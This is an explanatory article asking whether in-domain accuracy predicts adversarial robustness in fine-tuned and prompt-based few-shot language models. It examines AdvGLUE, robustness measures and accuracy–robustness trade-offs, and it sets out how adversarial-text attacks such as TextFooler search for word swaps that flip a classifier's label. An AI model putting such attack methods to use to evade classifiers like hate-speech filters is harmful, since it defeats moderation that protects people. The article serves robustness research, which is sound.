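# Does in-domain accuracy predict adversarial robustness in pretrained language models?

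## What are in-domain accuracy, adversarial text and the two ways of training being compared?

In-domain accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples from the same source as its training data that a model labels correctly. Many papers call it clean accuracy. It is the usual measure of a language model adapted to a task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Adversarial accuracy is the share a model labels correctly when someone has altered or written the text to make a model err, but a human reader would still give the original label. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy on such text.

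The difference matters when the people who write the input have a reason to fool the model, as they do on a social platform that filters hate speech. Developers often measure only in-domain accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Nookala, Verma and colleagues asked how reliably in-domain accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy, and whether that depends on how the model was trained. They compared models trained on a whole labelled dataset with models trained on 64 examples per class. For most of the models trained on fewer examples, they rephrased the task as filling in a blank.

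### A model that fills in blanks

The models in that comparison began as masked language models, networks that learn to guess hidden words in ordinary text before they are given a task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, developed at Google, in *BERT*. Their training program picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network learned to predict each one from the text on both sides. The program replaced most of the chosen tokens with a blank marker. For the remaining fifth, it substituted a random token or kept the original, so that the network would not depend on a marker that doesn't appear in later tasks. This stage is called pretraining, and it needs no human labels because the text itself contains the answers. BERT was pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

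The prediction works as follows. The network turns every position in the input into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole passage. Let h be the vector at the blank. The network also holds one vector w(v) for each entry v in its vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in BERT. The probability that v belongs in the blank is

p(v) = exp(w(v) · h) / Σ exp(w(u) · h),

where the sum runs over every entry u in the vocabulary. A word gets a high probability when its own vector fits the vector at the blank better than the other words' vectors do.

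Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on the same word-guessing exercise as BERT, but for longer and on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes rather than 16). They dropped a second exercise, in which BERT had to tell whether one passage followed another. ALBERT, which Nookala and colleagues used for their main results, is a later, lighter relative of BERT. Its largest version has 235 million weights, compared with 340 million in the larger BERT.

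### Full fine-tuning

A masked language model outputs probabilities for words, but a review filter has to output a label, so full fine-tuning adds a classification layer to the model. Every input to BERT starts with an extra token that stands for no word, the classification token, and the network computes a vector for it as it does for every other token. The classification layer turns this vector into one score per label, and the scores into probabilities. The new layer's weights start out random. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts them together with all the pretrained weights, so that the correct label becomes more probable. With a large dataset, this works well and takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times for each task, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

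This procedure is harder to use with small datasets. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that a two-label task adds 2,048 random weights to the large version of RoBERTa, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. The new layer also has little useful input at the start, because the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. Classic few-shot fine-tuning follows the same procedure, including the new layer, with only a few examples per class.

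### Prompt-based fine-tuning

The alternative is to pose the task in the form the network already knows. Take a review that reads "this was probably the best pizza in entire city". The developer appends a short phrase with a blank in it:

*this was probably the best pizza in entire city. It was \_\_\_\_.*

The network then computes probabilities for the blank, as in pretraining. If "great" scores higher than "terrible", the label is positive; otherwise it is negative. The added phrase is the template, the assignment of words to labels is the verbalizer, and together they make up the prompt. Training still updates the network's weights, in this case to raise the probability of "great" for this review, but it doesn't require a new layer because the word vectors w("great") and w("terrible") already exist.

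Tasks with two sentences work the same way. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), which set out the scheme of template and verbalizer, uses the pair "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie". It puts a question mark and a blank between the sentences, and the label depends on whether "Yes" or "No" fits the blank better.

They also explain why a prompt should help when examples are scarce. Suppose one text praises a pizza and has label 1, while another complains that better sushi costs half as much and has label 2. A third text calls a pizza average and not worth the price. The first two texts don't settle which label the third should get, because the labels might stand for the kind of food or for something else. Once we know that the task is to decide whether a text mentions prices, the third text clearly gets label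 2. Unlike a randomly initialised layer, a prompt can provide this information.

Prompt-based fine-tuning gave much higher in-domain accuracy than classic fine-tuning when Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 16 examples per class. It scored 92.7% on film reviews, against 81.4% for classic fine-tuning, and 77.2% against 48.4% on a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another. The choice of label words also matters. Swapping "great" and "terrible", so that each stood for the wrong label, cut the film-review score to 83.2%. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, but the reverse assignment gave 86.2% and much less stable results. So some of the benefit probably comes from reusing a trained output step, not only from what the label words mean.

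### What "few-shot" means

K is the number of labelled training examples per class. With K = 16, a two-label task has 32 training examples and a three-label task has 48. Results from such small samples depend heavily on which examples are drawn, so Gao and colleagues drew five random samples for each task and averaged the results. Nookala and colleagues also report averages of five runs. Their main setting was K = 64, which gives 128 examples for a two-label task, while the full dataset may have hundreds of thousands.

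Full fine-tuning and prompt-based few-shot training therefore differ in both the amount of labelled data and the way the model produces its label. Classic few-shot fine-tuning differs from full fine-tuning only in the amount of data, so including it in the comparison helps separate the two effects.

In-context learning is also called "few-shot", but it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer writes some worked examples into the model's input, adds the new case at the end, and lets the model continue the text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as learning that happens while the model is in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method famous with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. That paper also uses K for the number of examples, but its K counts all the examples in the input,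 typically 10 to 100, rather than training examples per class. LM-BFF, the plain prompt-based method in the 2023 study, updates the weights but also puts worked examples in the input.

### The tasks

Most of the experiments use tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of its datasets appear repeatedly. They provide six tests because one of them, MNLI, has two test sets.

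| Test | What the model has to tell | Training examples | Random guessing | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1/2 | 51% |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 1/2 | 63% |
| MNLI matched | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 1/3 | 35% |
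| MNLI mismatched | the same, on kinds of text that the training set lacks | (same set) | 1/3 | 35% |
| RTE | whether one passage entails another or not | 2,500 | 1/2 | 53% |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question | 105,000 | 1/2 | 51% |

The last column comes from the label counts of the development sets, the public portion that researchers normally test on. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists these counts for most of the tasks. QQP stands out because a program that always answers "not the same" is right 63% of the time.

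An accuracy of 50% is chance level on SST-2 but well above chance on MNLI. MNLI mismatched is not strictly in-domain, because its sentences come from different kinds of writing than the training data. Nookala and colleagues still count it as ordinary test data, and nobody designed it to fool a model.

### What adversarial text looks like

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the main source of adversarial examples for these tasks. The benchmark was built largely by altering GLUE examples, and some of the alterations are tiny. In one film review, changing "bubble" to "bybble" in the phrase "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

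Other attacks swap words for near-synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When a program called TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", an older type of neural network classified the review as positive. To choose which words to replace, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's score changes. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 similar words of the same part of speech, discarding any that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of similarity. It stops if a swap changes the model's label; otherwise it keeps the most damaging swap and moves on to the next word.

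This search distinguishes an adversarial example from a noisy one. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under the attack. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

An attacker can also leave the original words alone and add something irrelevant. In one AdvGLUE item, the first sentence is "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn", and the second, which follows from it, says that Severn said the people were not welcome there. Adding "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence doesn't change whether it follows, but it changed the models' answer to contradiction. Adding a random web link to the end of a question can also change a model's answer.

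Finally, people write some adversarial examples themselves, either one by one or as templates for a program to fill. In a simple one, a reviewer calls a film perfect and adds that they used to find it annoying. The review is positive, but models classified it as negative. Another example asks on what day the Super Bowl took place and supplies a sentence with the date of the "Champ Bowl", which shares words with the question but does not answer it. These examples do not have to be altered versions of existing text, so they can test harder problems as well as disguised ones.

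An adversarial change to a text must leave its true label the same. If the change turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that answers "negative" is right and should not be counted as fooled. Jin and colleagues also require that the meaning stay the same and that the text read naturally. AdvGLUE has a looser standard for naturalness and keeps misspellings as long as human readers still agree on the label.

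It is hard for a program to ensure that an altered text keeps its correct label. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. If a synonym program replaces "kid" with "girl" in the conclusion, the conclusion no longer follows. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of sentence pairs. Some of that disagreement is ordinary human inconsistency, but some must come from alterations that changed the correct label. Human checking helps, and AdvGLUE uses it for most of its machine-made items, but one of its published examples still looks doubtful. An attack changed the age in a question about learning martial arts from 26 to 24. The question it is paired with also asks about 24, but the official label is still "not equivalent".

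### The question in exact form

There are reasons to expect either way of training to produce the more robust model. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fine-tuned on a large but narrow dataset can exploit accidental regularities in it, which raises the test score without improving the model's grasp of the task. If so, few-shot training should be safer, because it gives the model less of this narrow data to overfit. But a model trained on 64 examples per class has also seen far fewer ways of phrasing the same thing, so unusual wording may mislead it more easily.

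The question has two parts. The first is whether a model that beats another on in-domain data also beats it on adversarial data. The second is whether a model's in-domain accuracy predicts how much its accuracy will drop on adversarial data.

In-domain accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on adversarial text. Suppose model A scores 95% on in-domain text and model B scores 90%. If every model lost a third of its accuracy under attack, A would fall to about 63% and B to 60%, and we could predict both scores from in-domain accuracy. If A fell to 70% and B to 40%, in-domain accuracy would still identify the better model but would be little help in predicting how much accuracy B lost. If A fell to 50% and B to 60%, choosing the model with higher in-domain accuracy would mean choosing the one that did worse under attack. The comparison of training methods also tests whether two models with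 the same in-domain accuracy, one fully fine-tuned and the other trained on a few prompted examples, lose the same amount of accuracy under attack.

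## How is the loss under attack measured, and what does each measure hide?

A model's measured accuracy loss under attack depends on which adversarial examples are used and on the formula that combines clean and adversarial accuracy into one number. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Nookala and colleagues took all their adversarial examples from AdvGLUE, so any bias in that benchmark carries over to their comparison of training methods.

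### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues took all 872 SST-2 sentences and all 277 RTE pairs from GLUE's development sets, and sampled 1,000 examples from each of the larger sets. They applied ten automatic attacks to these examples and added items from four collections of human-written examples and templates, for 14 methods in all.

Five of the automatic attacks, including TextFooler, change words. Another of the five, TextBugger, introduces typing errors, such as a space inside a word or a zero in place of the letter o. BERT-ATTACK hides an important word and replaces it with words that BERT predicts for the blank. SememePSO looks up substitutes in HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, and CompAttack combines these approaches. The other five automatic attacks work on whole sentences. Three rephrase them, and two append irrelevant material.

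Many of these attacks, including TextFooler, need a model to work against. That model is called a surrogate when the examples produced with it are used to test other models. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates, all fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble that combines the predictions of several RoBERTa models. They then filtered the resulting examples in three steps.

1. An example made against one surrogate had to fool the other two as well.
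2. If a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words, they dropped the example. Among the rephrased sentences, they kept those that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in if at least four of them chose the same label and that label matched the original one.

The appended distractions and the human-written items did not go through these steps. Wang and colleagues considered them valid by design or relied on others' earlier checks. These items make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test set examples (35%).

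The AdvGLUE test set contains the altered versions of 90% of the original sentences, plus 90% of the human-written items. The remaining 738 examples form a public development set. The team initially kept the test set hidden, so researchers had to submit a model to a server to get a score. According to the AdvGLUE website, the team released the test set on 25 January 2024.

The development set is too small for fine comparisons. It has 81 examples for RTE and 78 for QQP, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. On the RTE test set, the margin is still nearly 6 points. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run is evaluated on the same few examples. Scores on the development and test sets also aren't interchangeable, because the balance of labels differs. On QQP, a program that always answers "not the same"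 would score 59% on the development set and 70% on the test set.

### What the filters removed

The filters removed about 90% of the automatically generated examples. For the five word-level attacks, these are the average percentages of generated examples lost at each step.

| Task | Did not fool all surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
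|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this result by saying that around 90% of the examples change the meaning or also mislead people, and Nookala and colleagues repeat that over 90% are invalid. The breakdown doesn't support that reading, because most examples failed at the first two steps, before any person saw them, and an example that fools only one surrogate may be valid.

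The better figure is the share of examples that annotators rejected out of those they saw, which ranges from 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MNLI. Even this overstates the damage done by the attacks, because people also disagree about unaltered text. Individually, the qualified annotators labeled only 80% of unaltered MNLI pairs correctly. If their errors were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about a quarter of those pairs. That leaves a large share of rejections that only the attacks can explain.

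Invalid examples make models look less robust than they are. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report that TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, which counts as a successful attack, although most readers would probably call the new text negative too. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

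Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher estimate: between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four word-substitution programs did not preserve meaning. They asked people to rate single replacements on a seven-point scale and required an average of at least 5. They then estimated the share of valid attacks as

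Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of replacements that pass. For TextFooler, q was about 24% when the raters saw the surrounding text. An attack that replaces two words is then valid about 6% of the time, and one that replaces three words about 1% of the time.

This standard is stricter than a test of robustness needs. A film review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative, so the 96–99% figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used substitution methods also produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that programs using the dictionary WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

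Experiments that attack models automatically and count every changed answer as a failure therefore overstate the loss somewhat. The size of this error may also differ between models, because a model that interprets the altered text well will change its answer when the meaning has really changed, and that change will be counted as a failure.

### Examples chosen against fully fine-tuned models

AdvGLUE's human checks address wrong labels, but its first filter introduces another bias. It keeps only examples that fool BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on GLUE, so models that make the same mistakes will score badly. Newly trained copies of BERT did worse than random guessing on every AdvGLUE task. Examples that were merely hard would leave a model near chance, so scores below chance suggest that the examples target BERT's particular errors.

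In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 pretrained models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the vectors it computes for a set of examples, then removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right. On MNLI, most fully fine-tuned models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

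The ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model ranked lower when its own pretrained version had done the filtering, and none ranked higher. The hard examples left after filtering also included more on which human annotators disagreed. AdvGLUE's four-out-of-five rule reduces this problem.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model. On the two rounds written against the large version of RoBERTa, most models scored about at chance, while RoBERTa itself scored well below chance. They had only two such target models, so this evidence is weaker than their filtering results. It is still relevant because 193 items in AdvGLUE's test set come from ANLI.

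A model can therefore score well on a filtered benchmark without being better than the model used to filter it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that a model can do so either by making fewer errors than the filtering model or by making different ones. The benchmark doesn't detect the different errors because it has no examples that test for them.

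Wang and colleagues reply that examples which fool several models expose weaknesses that models share. They cite ELECTRA, which was pretrained differently and averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE, lower than RoBERTa's 50.2%. This shows that the examples are hard for models other than the surrogates, but the surrogates could still be at an extra disadvantage. The result also provides little evidence about few-shot training, because the ELECTRA model was fully fine-tuned on GLUE too.

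A model trained on 64 examples per class has seen very little of that training data, so it may make different errors. If so, AdvGLUE would overstate the robustness of few-shot models. Measuring by how much would require a second set of examples, made against few-shot surrogates and filtered in the same way.

### In-domain and adversarial scores from different sentences

A drop in accuracy is easiest to interpret when the same sentences are tested before and after alteration. The 747 human-written items in the AdvGLUE test set have no unaltered GLUE original, and they make up about a fifth of its MNLI examples. One of them states that two people could clean their house in 3 hours if Anne worked twice as fast, and the model has to infer that they could then do it in less than 6 hours. A model that gets this wrong may just be bad with numbers. Its in-domain score wouldn't show that weakness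 because it comes from ordinary MNLI pairs, so the failure would be counted as a loss under attack.

The problem also affects the altered items. In-domain accuracy normally covers GLUE's whole development set, whereas AdvGLUE contains only the sentences that remained after the attacks and filtering. If these sentences were harder than average, models would score lower on them even without the alterations. The SST-2 test set also draws its 1,262 altered sentences from fewer than 800 originals, so its examples are not independent and the usual calculation gives too small a margin of error.

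A paired comparison would fix much of this by counting how often a model answers an original sentence correctly but its altered version incorrectly. The AdvGLUE development set published in March 2023 makes this easier because it includes the originals. Human-written items without an original can't be compared this way.

### Fixed test sets and live attacks

AdvGLUE is a fixed test set, so every model is tested on the same prepared examples. In a live attack, a program searches for examples that fool the specific model being tested. *TextAttack* (2020) made live attacks easy to run by putting 16 published attacks into one toolkit, where a single command runs any of them against a model.

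A fixed test set such as AdvGLUE can miss a model's own weak points, because the model may handle the sentences that were difficult for the surrogate models but fail on some other kind of wording. Nookala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the internal workings of the tested models to create their examples. They defend the choice by arguing that human checking gives valid labels and that a shared set allows a fair comparison.

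A live attack can find those weak points, but its result depends on how extensively it searches. A model that withstands a small number of queries may fail after a larger number. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compares its attack with two others that used at least 20 and 50 times as many queries to the target model.

The result also depends on which changes the attack allows. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than an earlier program, GeneticAttack. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity score as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did better.

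A fixed test set tends to overstate robustness because its examples were not chosen to target the tested model's weaknesses. A live attack without human checks tends to understate robustness because some of the attacks counted as successful have changed the example's true label. People could check the examples found against each model, but then every new model would need new annotators.

### Turning two accuracies into one number

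Let a be a model's in-domain accuracy, b its adversarial accuracy, and c the accuracy of random guessing. The absolute drop is a − b, in percentage points. The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

relative drop = (a − b) / a × 100.

Nookala and colleagues use the relative drop to gauge how surprised a developer who had relied on the in-domain score would be. It suits that purpose if accuracy tends to fall by a constant fraction. But part of any accuracy comes from luck, and an attack removes that part less easily. A program that guesses at random between two labels scores 50% both before and after an attack, so its relative drop is zero and it looks perfectly robust.

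The chance-corrected drop removes the accuracy that guessing would provide:

chance-corrected drop = (a − b) / (a − c) × 100.

One way to derive the chance-corrected drop is to assume that a model answers a share k of the examples correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, both written as fractions, then a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c). The chance-corrected drop is the percentage by which k falls under attack.

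Two hypothetical models on a two-label task illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Under attack, model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 65%, and model B's falls from 70% to 50%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model with the smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 20 points | B |
| Relative drop | 31.6% | 28.6% | B |
| Chance-corrected drop | 67% | 100% | A |

By the first two measures, B is more robust. But B's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, so the attack has removed all of its advantage over guessing. k falls from 90% to 30% for A, and from 40% to zero for B. Measures that ignore chance favour models with low in-domain accuracy, and few-shot models usually have lower in-domain accuracy than fully fine-tuned ones.

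The chance-corrected drop exaggerates small changes when a model starts close to chance. On a two-label task, a fall from 52% to 51% counts as a 50% drop. The assumption about guessing also fails on examples that push models below chance. BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI falls from 85.8% to 28.7%, which is a drop of 109% because chance on this three-label task is about 33%.

The right baseline isn't always obvious, either. On AdvGLUE's QQP test set, random guessing scores 50%, but always answering "not the same" scores 70%, higher than any of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested.

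For this reason, researchers often also report an F1 score for QQP. F1 combines precision, the share of question pairs labeled equivalent that really are, with recall, the share of equivalent pairs the model finds. A model that never labels a pair equivalent gets an F1 of zero. The choice between accuracy and F1 can matter more than the difference between training methods. In the 2023 study, the fully fine-tuned ALBERT model's accuracy on QQP fell from 92.3% to 56.4%, a relative drop of 39%, while its F1 fell from 89.5% to 32.4%, a relative drop of 64%.

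The usual measure for live attacks is attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts attacked. Programs normally attack only texts that the model first labels correctly, in which case the success rate equals the relative drop in accuracy. TextFooler's attack on film reviews cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 74.5 / 86.0, or 87%. If a researcher also counts texts that the model already got wrong as failed attacks, the success rate equals the absolute drop instead. Neither equality holds for a fixed test set, because its adversarial examples are not altered versions of the sentences used to measure in-domain accuracy.

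Like relative drops, success rates therefore don't account for chance. They also hide what changes the attack was allowed to make. Hauser and colleagues cut the success rate of PWWS, an attack based on WordNet, from 65% to 16% against the same model on news articles just by requiring replacement words to be moderately similar to the originals.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, unlike any of these formulas, takes account of how other models with the same in-domain accuracy behave. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for models that recognise objects in photographs. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but it started 10 points higher, so we need to know how much of that advantage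 should have carried over.

To find out, Taori and colleagues tested 78 ordinary models on both the standard test set and the new one. They then fitted a line that gives the expected accuracy on new data, β(a), for a model with in-domain accuracy a. They fitted the line after converting each accuracy x to ln(x / (1 − x)), a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. Effective robustness is the distance from the line:

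effective robustness = b − β(a).

An ordinary model scores about zero, and a positive score means the model does better on the new data than its in-domain accuracy predicts.

If ordinary models with 95% in-domain accuracy average 68% under attack, and those with 70% average 45%, then the invented model A has an effective robustness of −3 points and model B of +5. B again scores higher, even though it does no better than chance under attack. Because a method could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the new data, Taori and colleagues also report how much the method changes a given model's accuracy on the new data.

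The measure works only if ordinary models lie close to a single line, and choosing test examples that a particular model gets wrong can break that pattern. Taori and colleagues found this with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because the network ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Among the most accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A single line fitted to all the models would therefore misjudge both groups.

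AdvGLUE's filtering against BERT and RoBERTa could produce a similar bend. A fair baseline for few-shot models would also need ordinary, fully fine-tuned models that score as low on in-domain text as the few-shot models do. Without them, the line has to be extrapolated to in-domain scores where nobody has measured it.

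## Does in-domain accuracy predict adversarial accuracy among fully fine-tuned models?

The evidence so far suggests that in-domain accuracy only weakly predicts adversarial accuracy among fully fine-tuned models. It separates the original BERT from the stronger models that followed, but it poorly predicts which of those stronger models will be most accurate under attack. Few-shot training therefore doesn't break a tight relationship, since there isn't one among fully fine-tuned models.

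### Why accuracy need not predict robustness

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. In-domain accuracy depends only on whether each test example falls in the correct region. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how close the example is to the region's boundary and how far the attacker can move the example.

Let m be an example's margin, the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The model is right when m is above zero. Suppose an attacker can lower every margin by up to r. Then

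in-domain accuracy = share of examples with m > 0,

adversarial accuracy = share of examples with m > r.

Two models with the same in-domain accuracy can differ in adversarial accuracy. Suppose models A and B each label 90 out of 100 reviews correctly, and r is 2. If A has 80 reviews with margins above 2 and B has only 20, the attack reduces A's accuracy to 80% and B's to 20%.

Measuring the margins on unaltered text wouldn't be enough to answer this question, because r also differs between models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes both r and every margin ten times as large without changing any of its answers. A model that relies on a few conspicuous words will also have a large r if the attacker can replace those words.

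Adversarial accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the model. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a classifier's accuracy falls from 76.8% in-domain to 44.3%, 27.6% or 5.8% under three different attack programs. The most damaging program changes almost twice as many words as the others. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) used changes fixed in advance, with no search, and in the cases it shows, they barely moved the confidence of an accurate spam filter.

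### A case where accuracy costs robustness

Raising in-domain accuracy can even lower robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time.

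The average of all the weak features is far more informative. Averaging keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d, which is 0.01 here. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only x₁.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time, so the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls below 1%. The same shift can't turn x₁ from +1 into −1, so the less accurate classifier keeps its 95% accuracy.

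Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If in-domain accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

adversarial accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 96% in-domain accuracy can have at most 76% adversarial accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs where x₁ and the weak features point to different labels. When someone attacks an example with label +1, its weak features look like those of label −1, but x₁ still equals +1 in 95% of cases. The same combination occurs in unaltered data for the 5% of examples with label −1 where x₁ is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so an answer of +1 is right for the attacked example and wrong for the unaltered one. Because the combination is 19 times as common under attack, each percentage point of in-domain accuracy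 that the classifier loses can raise its adversarial accuracy by at most 19 points.

The conflict lies in the task itself, so more data doesn't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training of a standard type of linear classifier leads to the fragile solution, with over 99% accuracy in-domain and under 1% under attack. Training on attacked examples gives 95% on both.

The attacker in the theorem shifts every feature slightly, whereas someone attacking a text has to replace whole words or characters, and usually replaces only a few. A classifier that relies on many weakly informative words might even be harder to attack this way.

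The artificial task is also built so that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. People come close to being both on adversarial text. On AdvGLUE's filtered examples, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, although AdvGLUE's agreement rule partly guarantees that figure. Tsipras and colleagues point out that trained models may rely on fragile features even where a robust solution exists. So their result shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't imply that the more accurate of two language models will be less robust.

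*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) followed 231 image classifiers through fine-tuning and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness in the early stages. The evidence for text is more mixed.

### Ten models on AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on AdvGLUE, all fine-tuned on GLUE's training sets. Besides models already mentioned, the ten included T5, a Google model that writes its answers as text, and DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model based on BERT. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are training methods meant to increase robustness, and the brackets show which pretrained model each was applied to. The relative drops are calculated from the two averages.

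| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 55% |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 34% |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 | 42% |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 | 45% |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 36% |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 45% |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 37% |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 | 48% |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 61% |
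| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 | 65% |

ELECTRA is the most accurate model in-domain but has the third-lowest score under attack. T5 is almost 3 points less accurate than ELECTRA on GLUE but 15 points more accurate on AdvGLUE.

Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation between these averages. Calculated across all ten models, it is 0.77, but that depends almost entirely on the two BERT-based models at the bottom. Without them, it is 0.09. The model with the higher GLUE average also has the higher AdvGLUE average in 33 of the 45 pairs among all ten models, but in only 16 of the 28 pairs among the other eight, where 14 would be expected by chance.

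Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. Even if they were independent, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.7 to 0.7. Leaving out one more model changes the correlation to 0.55 if that model is ELECTRA, or to −0.37 if it is InfoBERT. The eight GLUE averages also lie within about 4 points of each other, so even a real relationship would be hard to see. Their AdvGLUE averages spread over 19 points, though, and in-domain accuracy accounts for very little of that spread.

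The 0.77 correlation may partly reflect which models AdvGLUE used as surrogates. BERT was one of them, which may partly explain the low scores of the two BERT-based models. Because these two also have the lowest in-domain accuracy, their low scores raise the correlation. RoBERTa was also a surrogate, and four of the remaining eight models start from it. Those four average 50% on AdvGLUE, compared with 59% for T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, although the two groups have almost the same average on GLUE. Some of that gap may come from the filter rather than from a real difference in robustness.

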